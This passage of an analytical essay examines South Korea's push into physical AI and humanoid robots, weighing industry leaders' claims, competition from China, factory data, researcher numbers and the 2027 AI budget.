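Besides commenting on this subject, Zhang now runs Tomorrow Robotics, a company he founded that develops AI models for robots, and chairs the K-Humanoid Alliance. The industry ministry launched the alliance in April 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea forms K-Humanoid Alliance* (2025). About 40 companies and universities joined, and the government planned to invest more than 1 trillion won in humanoids by 2030, according to Wowtale's *‘K-Humanoid Alliance’ Launches to Lead Next-Gen Robotics Revolution* (2025). In July 2026, Zhang's company agreed to develop industrial humanoids with Rainbow Robotics, according to Edaily's *투모로로보틱스, 레인보우로보틱스와 피지컬 AI 기술 협력* (2026).

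So when Zhang gives the government an A minus for its AI policy and asks it to spend more on physical AI, he is asking for money that could reach his own company and its partners. His prediction that "the appliance of the future is a humanoid", which Lee quotes in *AI gets a body, and capital changes its gaze*, deserves similar caution. His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

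*휴머노이드 양산 시대, 韓 부품 생태계·파운데이션 모델 선점해야* (설, 2026) reports an October 2026 talk by Hwang Jung-hoon, who heads a robotics centre at the state-backed Korea Electronics Technology Institute. Hwang said that every AI company had already trained on public data, and that the valuable data was now inside factories, in production records and the judgement of experienced workers. His institute had recorded skilled workers polishing metal by remote control and used the recordings to train a robot. He also saw an opening in parts, since actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints, make up about 70% of the hardware cost of Tesla's Optimus, and American companies depend on Korea and Japan for components.

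China is the world's largest manufacturer, so it is difficult to accept Hwang's view that hardly any country besides Korea and Japan had such factory data. Atkinson and Kim (2025), in *Koreas Next Frontier Competing Through Physical AI*, describe China's aim as full automation at scale, including "dark factories" that need no workers on the floor. Chinese companies are also collecting robot training data on a large scale with state support, and the technology chief of a Beijing humanoid centre expects robots to work regularly in industry in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *탕지엔 중국 로봇혁신센터 CTO “2027년 피지컬 AI 로봇 상시 근무 열린다*. Korea's data may be better in the industries it leads, such as memory chips and shipbuilding, but it will probably face competition.

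Korean companies also have to agree to share their data. The records most useful for training robots are often trade secrets, and a manufacturer has little reason to give them to a start-up that also works for its rivals. Zhang points to a government "data factory" project meant to collect data from industrial sites.

Zhang's other main claim is that software, not hardware, will decide the contest. Asia Business Daily's *Current Status of South Korea’s Robot Software Competitiveness* supports the general point, reporting that countries' hardware is becoming more alike while their software is not. But it describes Korea's robot software industry as "sandwiched" between the United States and China, so if Zhang is right, Korea has chosen to compete in a field where it is already behind.

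Two other Korean executives dispute the claim itself. Eom Yun-seol of the robot maker A-Robot told 진, in *가성비 하드웨어가 병목*, that hardware was the bottleneck because humanoids had to become much cheaper. Choi Hong-seop of Maum AI said in 진's *휴머노이드 경쟁, 정부가 첫 고객 돼야* that the same AI model moves differently in different robots. Chinese companies therefore develop the body, the model and the data together, and he expected neither the best model nor the cheapest body to win alone. Like Zhang, both executives have products to sell, but Choi's view fits Korea's strengths better than Zhang's slogan about software, because Korea's factories are a reason to build robots and their models together.

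University laboratories show how far Korea has to go on hardware. A government robotics manager told 설 (2026), in *사람처럼 뛰고 돈다"…대학 연구팀이 만든 ‘K-휴머노이드’ 현장*, that many of them used the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and often had no Korean parts. The Korean company Robotis gave its humanoid and basic software to teams at four universities, including SNU, and within about a month they had taught it taekwondo kicks, handstands and dance routines. This is a quick way to train roboticists, but these skills are still well short of what assembly-line work requires.

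The government is backing both sides of the argument. Asia Business Daily's *Explosive Growth in the Humanoid Market... MOTIE Reviews Strategies with Robot Companies* reported in March 2026 that the industry ministry had been promoting Korean-made components and factory trials. By August the government was also betting on the "brain" of physical AI, according to Money Today's *Even if China has robots, it's not everything* (2026).

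### Whether Korea can afford to compete

The economic commentator Kim Sang-cheol argued against the top-three goal in March 2025, in Asia Business Daily's *Establishing 'AI Sovereignty' Should Take Priority Over Developing Korean-Style AI*. Stargate was worth about 730 trillion won, compared with 2 trillion for Korea's national computing centre. China had more than 400,000 AI researchers, compared with Korea's 20,000. Kim concluded that Korea could not lead the industry and should focus on AI that reflects its own data and culture, and on a few specialised fields where it could be the best.

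On Kim's figures, Korea has more researchers per person than China, which has 20 times as many researchers but about 27 times the population. But companies at the frontier compete on totals, and according to the science ministry's 2025 plan, Korea produced only about 2% of the top fifth of the world's AI researchers, against 47% for China and 18% for the United States.

More encouragingly, the same plan cites a Stanford count from May 2024 that put Korea level with Israel in third place, with 10 foundation models, though the United States had 133 and China 55. It also puts Korean AI technology at 88.9% of the American level. The 2019 strategy started from 82% and aimed for 95% by 2030, so if the two figures are comparable, Korea was roughly on course. Both are estimates, however, and date from before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

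Zhang and Kim both want Korea to specialise, and Kim's belief that people matter more than GPUs would have fit the discussion at the City Hall meeting. They disagree about how high Korea should aim. Zhang still thinks it can reach the top three if it overcomes a cautious investment culture and a shortage of specialists.

Specialising in robots would still be expensive. Zhang told 진 that physical AI needs enormous capital because developers must gather and train on so many kinds of data, and gave the example of a start-up from Stanford, with about 13 students, that raised 600 billion won in its first round. Ha argues that no country except the United States and China can leave the competition to private companies, so the state has to help pay.

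On 2 December 2026 South Korea's National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 9.4 trillion won for AI, about 85% more than in 2026. Stargate's announced spending would still average about 19 times as much per year. This compares a government budget with a private plan and leaves out Korean companies' spending, but accounting for those differences would not close the gap.

The government seems not to have chosen between the two races, judging by how it divided the money. According to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, 4.6 trillion won is for GPUs, data and talent, and is meant to produce a Korean model that ranks with the world's best. Three "mega projects" share 800 billion won: physical AI models for manufacturing and defence, Korean technology for data centres, and new AI chips. Together, the three projects will receive only a third more than Zhang's Stanford start-up raised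 in its first round, though other programmes may add to the sum for robots.

When the budget passed, Koh Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, proposed a cheaper plan in which universities and manufacturers would test physical AI on real production lines, starting with assembly and inspection. Standard contracts would let smaller companies share data without revealing their secrets. He also asked the government to publish its rules for allocating GPUs early and to reserve some GPUs for university laboratories. Researchers at Korea University had described their waiting list nearly two years before.
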